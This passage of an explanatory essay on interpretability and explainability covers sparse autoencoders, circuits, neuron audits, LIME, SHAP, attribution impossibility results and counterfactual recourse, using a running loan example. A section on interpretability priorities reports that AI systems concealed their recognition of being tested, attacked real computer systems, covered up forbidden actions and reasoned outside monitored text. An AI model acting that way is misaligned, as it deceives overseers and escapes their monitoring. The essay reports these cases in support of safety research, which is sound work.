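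(distance between the recorded and rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the strengths of the features used)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. λ sets the penalty's strength.

In a small example, a layer has two neurons, whose activations on some input are 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features: (1, 0) for the first neuron alone, (0, 1) for the second alone, and (0.6, 0.8) for a combination of both. The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly by using the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a total of 7, or by using only the combination at strength 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. With λ at 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the combination. The penalty also slightly distorts the reconstruction, because the total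 loss is lowest when the combination's strength is 4.95 rather than 5.

Researchers label each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. They then estimate how much the features in one layer contribute to those in later layers, and keep the strongest connections. The result is a circuit, a diagram of how part of the network might produce some output.

At this stage the circuit is only a hypothesis, and researchers test it by intervening in the network. For example, a bank's network might have a feature for missed payments that seems to lower the score through a later feature for unreliable borrowers. Researchers could set the missed-payments feature to zero while the network processes A's application. If the circuit is right, the later feature should weaken and the score should rise. If the score rises but the later feature stays the same, missed payments affect the score by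 a different route. Researchers can also switch off everything outside the circuit. If the output then changes a lot, the circuit is missing something.

In the loan model, removing the missed payment always adds 0.8. Interventions in a network are harder to interpret because other parts of the network may compensate for the change, and the forced values may create combinations that no real application would produce.

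Interpretability methods can also find patterns that mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, they found brain activity that seemed to relate to the people's emotions. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce convincing explanations of networks with random parameters that have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat their explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty, and to test them against specific alternatives.

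### A famous circuit and what became of it

One of the field's most influential circuits comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found it in 2019 and published it with colleagues in 2020. A feature for cars seemed to spread across a group of dog-detecting neurons in the next layer they studied. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later layers could recover it, and the circuit became a standard example of superposition.

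The circuit explained very little of the network. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he had never seen another circuit like this one. He also now thinks the original reading of it was wrong, because no later part of the network uses the combination of dog neurons to recover the car, so nothing was hidden in them. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, he has also changed his mind about the cat-and-car neuron and now says it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

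Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, concludes that individual neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed. He retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He recalls that a 2023 OpenAI project on language models could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. His preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It suggests that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on where researchers draw the line between one job and several.

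Others at Goodfire reached similar conclusions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. According to a summary in testingthewaters's LessWrong forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations from one kind of language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

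Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the figure of 90%, because researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network combines it with the others. Similarly, every term in the hundred-term loan formula could have a clear label, and the refusal would still have no short explanation.

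### From full explanation to practical tools

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once described the company's goal as a kind of MRI that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. The need for practical tools has since become more urgent, and Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

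Interpretability is urgent partly because models have changed. Developers often monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

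Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and others on the team, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites as an influence Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested.

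*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates activations into ordinary language. Two copies of a language model are trained together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The reward increases with the accuracy of the rebuilt version. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so.

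The training rewards rebuilding the activations accurately but does not directly reward true or easily understood descriptions, so the second copy might recover the activations from a passage that would mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods. Such tools blur the boundary between interpretability and explainability, because the investigator reads another network's description of the model rather than following the model's own calculation.

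Within two months of each other, Cammarata argued that the outlook for understanding networks in detail was far better than he had feared, and Anthropic's team announced that it had turned to more immediate goals. Both could be right, because neurons may be easy to label while a full account of how they work together may take longer than a company can wait before deciding whether a model is safe to release.

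### Whether interpretability is the right goal

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is a clear enough idea to aim for. In a 2020 paper (summarised for general readers in Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability*, 2021), she argues that the term and related ones have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are of little help in solving the problems that led people to demand interpretability. She also questions whether black boxes are as serious a problem as most writers assume. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and they may be able to pursue that directly. An auditor who suspects that the bank treats some group unfairly can compare refusal rates and later defaults across groups without seeing the formula.

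The apartment experiments lend some support to the complaint about vagueness. The short visible formula made people better at predicting the model and worse at correcting it, so it makes little sense to ask whether the formula was simply more interpretable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure each effect separately. Rudin accepts that interpretability can have no single definition, but does not think this is a special weakness, because accuracy also has many competing measures and people choose the one that suits the task.

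Doing without interpretability altogether is harder, because comparing results only covers past cases, and the bank has to wait years to learn which borrowers default. An auditor who sees a weight of +0.02 on the debt ratio and −0.12 on repayments can tell, before the bank lends to anyone, that the formula will give high scores to people who owe a lot and repay very little each month.

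## Explainability: accounts produced for a model's output

A bank that uses a neural network usually runs a second program to account for the network's decisions. This is called post-hoc explanation because the model has already been trained. The program takes in the model and one case, such as A's application, and often a set of other cases for comparison. Many of these programs only need to feed inputs to the model and record the outputs, so they work on any model, including one that nobody can follow.

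The usual result is an attribution, which gives each input a number for its part in the output. The bank could turn the largest numbers into a sentence in A's refusal letter. Other programs search for a change to the input that would reverse the decision, and language models can write explanations of their own answers.

Sokol and Flach count something as an explanation only if the people who receive it gain understanding from it. A program cannot guarantee this understanding. It can only produce numbers, whose meaning depends on how it calculated them.

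### LIME

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") fits a simple formula that approximates a complex model near one case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method, tested it on text and images, and tested whether it helped people spot bad models.

To explain A's refusal, LIME first generates thousands of variations on the application, with slightly different incomes, debt ratios and missed payments. It runs each one through the bank's model and records the output. It then gives each variation a weight that depends on its distance from A:

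closeness = e^−(distance² / width²)

The analyst chooses the width. If it is 1, a variation at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 has a weight of only 0.02. Finally, LIME looks for the simple formula that minimises

sum over all variations of closeness × (model's output − formula's output)² + penalty for complexity

The penalty keeps the formula short, often by capping the number of inputs it uses. LIME varies a text by deleting words and an image by greying out patches of similar pixels.

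Applying LIME to the loan model's score recovers the bank's own weights, because the score is already a weighted sum. The probability of repayment follows a curve, so a straight line fitted very close to A describes the model well only near A. The best such line rises by about 0.0098, or roughly one percentage point, for each extra thousand of income. According to this line, A would need about 23,500 more income to reach a probability of one half, but the real figure is 20,000. With an extra 80,000, the line gives an impossible probability of 1.06, while the model gives 0.95.

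Even so, a local description can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified messages from online discussion groups as being about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of messages outside its training set correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a pattern peculiar to that collection and would probably have failed on messages from anywhere else.

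The method's inventors pointed out two limits. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they have a brown tint, greying out patches will not reveal this, since the tint is everywhere. If the model's output curves sharply even among close variations, no straight line will fit it well. An analyst can check for the second problem by measuring how well the formula matches the model on those variations.

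### SHAP

SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on Shapley values, which game theory uses to share a payout among players who earned it together. For A, the players are the three inputs, and the payout is the difference between A's score and a comparison applicant's.

Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 25 and 0.5 missed payments. The average score is then −1 + 2.5 − 1.0 − 0.4 = +0.1, so A is 1.1 points below average. To share out this gap, the analyst starts with the average applicant and replaces the average values with A's one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

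attribution of input i = sum over all groups S of the other inputs of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group S. v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have A's values and the others have comparison values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

In the loan model the order makes no difference, because each input adds its own amount regardless of the others. If the analyst also treats the inputs as independent, the formula shrinks to

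attribution = weight × (A's value − average value)

| Input | A | Average | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 0.05 × (−10) | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 × 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Debt ratio | 30 | 25 | −0.04 × 5 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | −1.1 |

The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose the bank's model also subtracted 0.6 points from the score of anyone who earns less than 45 and has at least one missed payment. A's score would fall to −1.6, and the gap would grow to 1.7. The whole penalty would appear at whichever of these two inputs the analyst changed later. Each order is equally common, so SHAP splits the penalty evenly between them. Income gets −0.8, missed payments −0.7 and the debt ratio still −0.2.

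The number of groups to try grows from eight with three inputs to more than a billion with 30. Lundberg and Lee therefore developed faster methods. One of them estimates the values from a sample of groups by fitting a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does.

They also proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties: they add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal because it seems to settle which numbers are correct. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof holds only once the analyst has decided how to value groups with missing inputs, and this choice affects the results.

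One such choice is the comparison applicant.

| Comparison applicant (income, debt ratio, missed payments) | Comparison score | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average: 50, 25, 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Same income, fewer debts: 40, 20, 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| All zeros: 0, 0, 0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Income is the main reason for A's refusal in the first row, irrelevant in the second and strongly in A's favour in the third. Each row correctly accounts for the gap between A and the applicant used for comparison. The letter suggested earlier, which attributed a loss of 1.2 points to debt and 0.8 to the missed payment, used the comparison in the last row without saying so. An applicant with no income is an odd comparison for A, and a bank that wanted to avoid discussing income could pick the second row.

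Another choice is whether to treat the inputs as independent. Suppose everyone who earns 40 has a debt ratio of 30, and everyone with a debt ratio of 30 earns 40. Knowing A's income then means knowing A's debt ratio too. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP to account for such links, although their practical methods often ignore them to reduce computation. With the links included, income and the debt ratio would split their joint −0.7 equally, at −0.35 each. Missed payments, still at −0.4, would become the largest factor, although neither A nor the formula had changed.

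### Heatmaps and surrogate models

Attributions for an image include a number for every pixel, so programs display them as a heatmap, with the most important areas in the brightest colours. The simplest heatmaps show gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated Gradients starts from a comparison image, often an all-black one, and gradually changes it into the real one. It adds up each pixel's effect along the way, and these totals sum to the difference in output between the two images.

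The choice of comparison image matters as much as the choice of comparison applicant. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) explain in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that comparing a photograph with a plain grey image makes the photograph's grey pixels seem to have no effect. Comparing it with a blurred copy suggests that the network responds only to texture, not colour, because the copy keeps the original's colours but loses its fine detail.

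A surrogate model imitates the whole system instead of one decision. The bank runs many applications through its network and trains a small decision tree or rule list to predict the network's outputs rather than whether the borrowers repaid. The bank then measures how often the surrogate's outputs match the network's.

The rule list described earlier, for example, could serve as a surrogate for the loan model. It reproduces A's refusal, but it also refuses anyone with two or more missed payments. An applicant with an income of 100, a debt ratio of 20 and two missed payments scores +1.6 in the formula, so the bank would grant the loan, but the surrogate would give a reason for refusing it. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. At that rate, about one applicant in seven would get an account of a decision the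 bank did not make.

### When methods disagree

LIME and SHAP explain A's score differently. LIME's largest weight is −0.8, for missed payments, when the inputs are kept in their own units. SHAP's largest attribution is −0.5, for income, which LIME gives a positive weight of 0.05. Neither result is wrong. LIME's weight for income is positive because LIME describes what would happen if an input changed, and more income would raise A's score. SHAP's attribution is negative because it reflects how A differs from other people, and A's income is lower than average.

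Disagreements like this are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

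The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs came top, in what order and with which sign. The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is

number of inputs in both top-k lists / k

For A, both methods have income and missed payments as the top two inputs, so feature agreement is 2/2, or 1. Rank agreement also requires inputs to have the same position in both lists, and it is 0 because the two are in opposite order. Sign agreement is 1/2.

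Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on models trained with court records, German credit data, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, rank agreement over the top eleven words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the court records, which have only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement tended to be worse with more inputs and more complex models. On the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that worked on single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

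Some of this probably has the same cause as the disagreement about A. On the court records, two methods that measure slopes agreed closely with each other, as did two others that multiply slopes by the size of the input or its distance from a comparison value. The two groups agreed poorly with each other, as one would expect if they measure different things.

This doesn't help a practitioner who thinks the methods measure the same thing. In an online study, people who work with these tools saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A bank could in principle run six methods and send A the explanation it liked best.

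### Inputs that overlap

Attributions can also change when the bank retrains its model. In the earlier example, monthly repayments had always been exactly half the debt ratio, so several pairs of weights fitted the past loans equally well. When SHAP treats the inputs as independent and uses an average repayment figure of 12.5, its attributions for A are different for each pair.

| Weights (debt ratio, repayments) | Attribution of debt ratio | Attribution of repayments |
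|---|---|---|
| −0.04, 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.02, −0.04 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| +0.02, −0.12 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The three models give A the same score, but A's debt ratio looks harmful in the first two and helpful in the last.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this problem and formalises the theorems in the proof checker Lean. When inputs overlap strongly, no ranking of inputs can at once be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it places every input above or below every other. Rankings from a single model can flip up to half the time. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many models, which makes them stable but leaves overlapping inputs tied.

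For A, a tie would mean a letter that cites both debt and repayments. That seems more honest than picking one, since the data cannot separate them. However, the bank decides with one model, and an average over several does not describe that model exactly. An auditor who wants to know how the current model treats debt still needs that model's attributions.

### What attributions reveal about changes

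People naturally read an attribution of −0.5 for income as advice to earn more. This reading is correct in the loan model, where dividing the attribution by income's distance from the average gives the weight (−0.5 / −10 = 0.05).

In a network, income could have the same attribution even if a small raise would lower A's score. Suppose income contributes 2.0 points to the score at 40, 1.8 at 45 and 2.5 at 50. A comparison with the average applicant again gives income an attribution of 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5. But if A earned another 5,000, the score would fall by 0.2, whereas in the loan model it would rise by 0.25. The attribution is calculated only from the contributions at 40 and 50, so it doesn't show the effect of a raise to an income in between.

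Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for any attribution and any behaviour of the model near a given input, a reasonably flexible network exists that has both. This holds for any method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for a comparison input, and which treats non-interacting features separately.

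The researchers framed the consequence as a test. An auditor sees only the attribution and must judge whether raising an input would raise the output. The auditor has one success rate for models where it would and another for models where it would not, each measured on the model the auditor is most likely to get wrong. The theorem shows that the two rates add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin already achieves with 0.5 for each.

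Bilodeau and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that ordinary networks are better behaved than this worst case. They first studied simple curves of the form a × xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. Under modest conditions on the comparison data, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked 20 cases per dataset. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to the level of guessing, both at finding the direction in which to change an input and at detecting which inputs mattered. LIME and plain gradients could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

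An attribution of zero is just as easy to misread. The researchers cite a study of clinical trials that treats Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results. In the loan example, income has an attribution of 0 whenever the comparison applicant earns 40, yet every extra thousand adds 0.05.

Their alternative is to test the model directly. To find out whether a raise would help A, the bank can rerun A's application with incomes of 41, 42 and so on, and compare the scores. This takes more runs if many inputs could change together, but it requires much less interpretation. It also suggests that attributions are better for describing how A compares with other applicants than for advising A on what to do.

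### Explanations that hide the real reason

LIME and SHAP both rely on artificial cases, which can look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest organisation could exploit this difference. They built models that discriminated by race or gender on real cases but produced innocent-looking explanations. Their data covered criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German borrowers.

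Later researchers have tried to make LIME and SHAP harder to fool. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, combines ideas from both. But a regulator would be unwise to accept a bank's explanations as proof that its model is fair. A model built to fool these methods still discriminates against real applicants, so comparing refusal rates between groups would expose it.

Fraud is probably much rarer than honest misreading, but the result shows that an explanation can look reasonable while leaving out the only input that mattered.

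### Explanations that add nothing

An explanation can also be true but useless, as when a letter tells A that the bank refused the loan because its model recommended refusal. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) therefore sets a higher standard than faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. To be informative, an explanation must also narrow down how the model behaves more than the prediction alone does.

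Gradients fail this standard for models whose output changes in steps, such as decision trees. The rule list above refuses everyone with A's debt ratio and an income below 50, so a tiny increase in A's income does not change the output, and the gradient with respect to income is zero. It would also be zero for almost any other applicant and any such list.

Whether an explanation helps people also depends on what they already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps over the words, reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added little because people could tell by reading the text. Similarly, an experienced loan officer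 may gain nothing from learning that missed payments count against A, but A may not have known that the bank looked at them.

### Whether an approximation can explain

Behind these practical failures lies a philosophical dispute. LIME's straight line is false of the curve it describes, and a surrogate rule list works nothing like the network it imitates. Some critics conclude that such things do not explain the model at all and merely supply plausible reasons after the event. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it in three premises:

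1. The explanation model computes a different function from the original.
2. It does not match the original perfectly.
3. A model with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding of the original.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because it would also rule out much of science. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, and a more accurate equation exists, but students who learn the simple law still understand something about gases. Biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

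He finds three benefits of idealisation in LIME. It makes the model simple enough to grasp, marks what can be ignored (for instance by greying out everything in a photograph except the cat's face), and isolates one pattern of interest from the many in the network. For A, the local line leaves out what would happen to people with very different incomes, which A may not need to know.

Mittelstadt and colleagues had already compared these methods to scientific models, but they drew a more cautious lesson. Engineers can safely use Newton's physics because they know that it fails at very small and very large scales. Anyone given an approximation of a model likewise needs to know where it is reliable, where it fails and where nobody has checked. Experts can use the approximation to explore the system, but a layperson who takes it for a description of the whole model will be misled.

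They also doubt that an approximation is what most people want. Research on everyday explanation suggests that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two relevant causes, and want to be able to ask follow-up questions. A list of attributions can't answer those questions. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, in which the interactive kind helped understanding the most but was used the least.

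Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that an explanation's falsehood is not by itself an objection to it, but asks whether LIME and SHAP succeed as idealisations. Some idealisations fail. In 2021 the Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution as if it travelled only 5 km from roads but much further from farms. This saved computing time but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped it. The gas law, by contrast, distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

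One of her tests follows from this. Removing the inputs that an explanation treats as irrelevant should leave the decision unchanged. For A, the bank could remove an input by resetting it to the average. If income is the reason for the refusal, A should still be refused after the other two inputs are reset, and A is, with a score of −0.4. But missed payments and the debt ratio also pass the test, with scores of −0.3 and −0.1. Any one of A's three values would be enough to get an otherwise average applicant refused. The test can expose an explanation that leaves out something essential, but the bank cannot use it to choose which of the three adequate reasons to put in the letter.

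Sullivan judges that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations, because they agree imperfectly with the original model and are easy to manipulate. Fleisher concedes that both problems are reasons to worry about many current uses, and defends only the claim that the methods can succeed, so the two disagree less than they appear to. The objection in principle seems weak, since a straight line does describe the loan model's probabilities near A, but this doesn't support any particular explanation until someone has checked it.

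Afroogh and colleagues raise a different objection, which they present as a paradox. If an explanation model matched the original model completely, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. They conclude that any useful explanation model must be unfaithful, or nobody can know whether it is faithful. This argument is strong against a short surrogate for an entire network but weaker against a local method, because a line can closely match a short stretch of a curve even when the whole curve is complex, and an analyst can measure the match by running more cases.

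Researchers also disagree about how much faithfulness should count. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which concerns software that detects fake reviews, criticises judging explanations only by how well they reflect the model's workings. Users may find a faithful explanation opaque or arbitrary, and a persuasive one may have little to do with what the model did. According to *Idealization and Explainable AI*, the right simplification depends on who the audience is and what they gain from it.

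The bank could remove much of the danger for somebody like A by stating the limits. It could write that each extra thousand of income raises the estimated chance of repayment by about one percentage point, for raises of up to 10,000. Over that range, the line stays within about one percentage point of the loan model's own probability.

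## Counterfactuals: what would have changed the outcome

A bank can find out whether a raise would help applicant A by rerunning the application with a higher income. A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a test. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations for automated decisions and gave them a standard form: the model returned this score because certain inputs had certain values, and it would have returned another score if those values had been different and everything else the same. The bank could write to A, "If your income had been 60,000 instead of 40,000, we would have granted the loan."

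A could use this sentence to understand the refusal, challenge it, plan a second application, or notice a mistyped income. A doesn't need to know how the model works, so the bank can keep its formula secret or use a network that nobody can understand.

### The search

Many changes would reverse the refusal, and most are useless to A. An income of ten million would do it. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that produces the desired output. Their program leaves the model as it is and looks for the altered application x′ that minimises

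λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the two applications. The first part grows as the output gets further from y′, the second grows as the altered application gets further from x, and λ sets the balance between them. The program solves the problem repeatedly with a larger λ each time until the output is close enough to y′.

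For A, f is the score and the target is 0. The distance adds up the changes, after dividing each one by the typical spread of that input among past borrowers:

d = sum over all inputs of |change in the input| / typical spread

Suppose the spreads are 10,000 for income, 10 for the debt ratio and 0.5 for missed payments. Another 10,000 of income then counts as a distance of 1, and so does removing half a missed payment.

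| λ | Income in the best solution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 50 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 58 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 59.8 | −0.01 |

The income approaches 60 but doesn't reach it, so the bank would round up. The other two inputs never change, because moving either one by a distance of 1 raises the score by only 0.4, while moving income by the same distance raises it by 0.5.

The loan model is simple enough to check the main alternatives by hand.

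| Change to A's application | New score | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60 | 0 | 2.0 | Granted |
| Debt ratio 5 | 0 | 2.5 | Granted |
| No missed payment | −0.2 | 2.0 | Refused |
| No missed payment, income 44 | 0 | 2.4 | Granted |
| No missed payment, debt ratio 25 | 0 | 2.5 | Granted |

The debt ratio had the smallest attribution in the earlier comparison with the average applicant, at −0.2, yet changing it alone can reverse the decision. Missed payments had an attribution of −0.4, but removing A's only missed payment isn't enough. The attributions measure how much A loses by differing from the average. A's debt ratio can fall far below the average of 25, but A's missed payments can't fall below zero.

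The same search works on a neural network, but it can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby without being the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### Choosing a distance

Wachter and colleagues suggest using the median absolute deviation as the typical spread. To calculate it for income, an analyst finds the median income, measures how far each borrower's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. If five borrowers earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 200, the result is 10. The standard deviation would be over 60 because of the one high earner. The method fails for a variable like missed payments if more than half of the borrowers have none, because the spread is then 0 and the formula divides by it.

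Measuring distance by the sum of the changes, rather than the sum of their squares, tends to leave most inputs unchanged. If the bank used squares, the nearest counterfactual for A would have an income of 48.8, a debt ratio of 23.0 and 0.65 missed payments.

Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and entrance exam scores. They then searched for the smallest changes to these inputs that would have given each of five students an average prediction. When they measured changes by unscaled squared distance, the search gave race fractional and negative values, although the data had only 0 for white and 1 for Black. After they restricted race to those two values, two students needed impossible previous grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The distance they recommended produced sensible answers, which changed only the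 exam score for the three white students but changed both the exam score and race for the two Black students, making them white.

Those answers showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual can show that an input matters, but an input it leaves out may matter just as much. Race never appeared in the white students' explanations, even though the same network made predictions for them.

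### From a different application to a plan of action

Recourse means the steps that a person affected by a decision can take to obtain a different one. A nearest counterfactual may not offer recourse, because it describes an applicant who would have succeeded, and the actual applicant may be unable to make the changes needed to match.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, attribute the problem to ignoring causal relations between features. The search treats A's income and debt ratio as independent, but the debt ratio is debt divided by income. If A earned 60,000 and still had a debt ratio of 30%, A would owe 18,000, which is 6,000 more than now. To follow the bank's sentence exactly, A would have to borrow that extra 6,000.

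Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of an action in three steps:

1. Work out from the person's data what stays fixed. A owes 30% of 40,000, or 12,000.
2. Change the input that the person acts on, in this case income.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it, then run the model.

For an income of I thousand, A's debt ratio becomes 1,200 / I, and the score is

s = −1 + 0.05 × I − 0.04 × (1,200 / I) − 0.8

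This reaches 0 when I is about 53.8. The raise also lowers A's debt ratio to 22.3, so the bank's figure of 60 overstates the income A needs by 6,200.

In one example, a loan applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The bank requires the salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. If people in this position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to meet the requirement.

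Ignoring how inputs affect each other can also produce advice that doesn't work. If a model predicts higher yields on higher ground, farmers might move a rice field uphill, but the field will also be colder there, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues proved that changing just the inputs listed in a counterfactual generally produces the case it describes only if those inputs don't affect any others.

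One study compared advice from ordinary counterfactuals with advice that accounted for causal relations, which it estimated from German credit data. For 50 people whom a model had classed as risky, the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the ordinary advice, but only one year under the causal advice if he also borrowed $800 less. The study measured effort as the size of each change relative to the range of that input, so the percentages don't measure hardship directly.

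The causal view also separates inputs by whether and how a person can change them. A person can change a bank balance directly, but can change a credit score only through something else, such as paying bills on time. Nobody can change their race. A can't change the missed payment either, because it has already happened, although it may stop counting if the bank looks only at recent years. Two of the four successful changes listed above can therefore help A understand the decision, but A can't make them.

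Accounting for causal relations between inputs is difficult because somebody has to know them. The link between income and the debt ratio is arithmetic, but few others are so clear. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They also pointed out that a clerical error in one input doesn't spread to the others, so treating inputs as independent suits somebody checking for mistakes. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a middle position. It assumes that a causal model exists but that nobody knows it, so it uses probabilities.

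In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed the counterfactual algorithms that work on any model and concluded that they lack a basis in causal theory and can present coincidental correlations as causes. Karimi and colleagues would prefer to call these algorithms' results "contrastive" explanations. A bank should probably use the causal relations it is sure of, such as the debt ratio's dependence on income, and avoid presenting the rest as advice.

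### What makes a counterfactual good

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred ways to generate counterfactuals, and they mostly judge them by the same few criteria.

| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Validity | The model really gives the desired output for the altered input |
| Closeness | The total change is small |
| Sparsity | Few inputs change |
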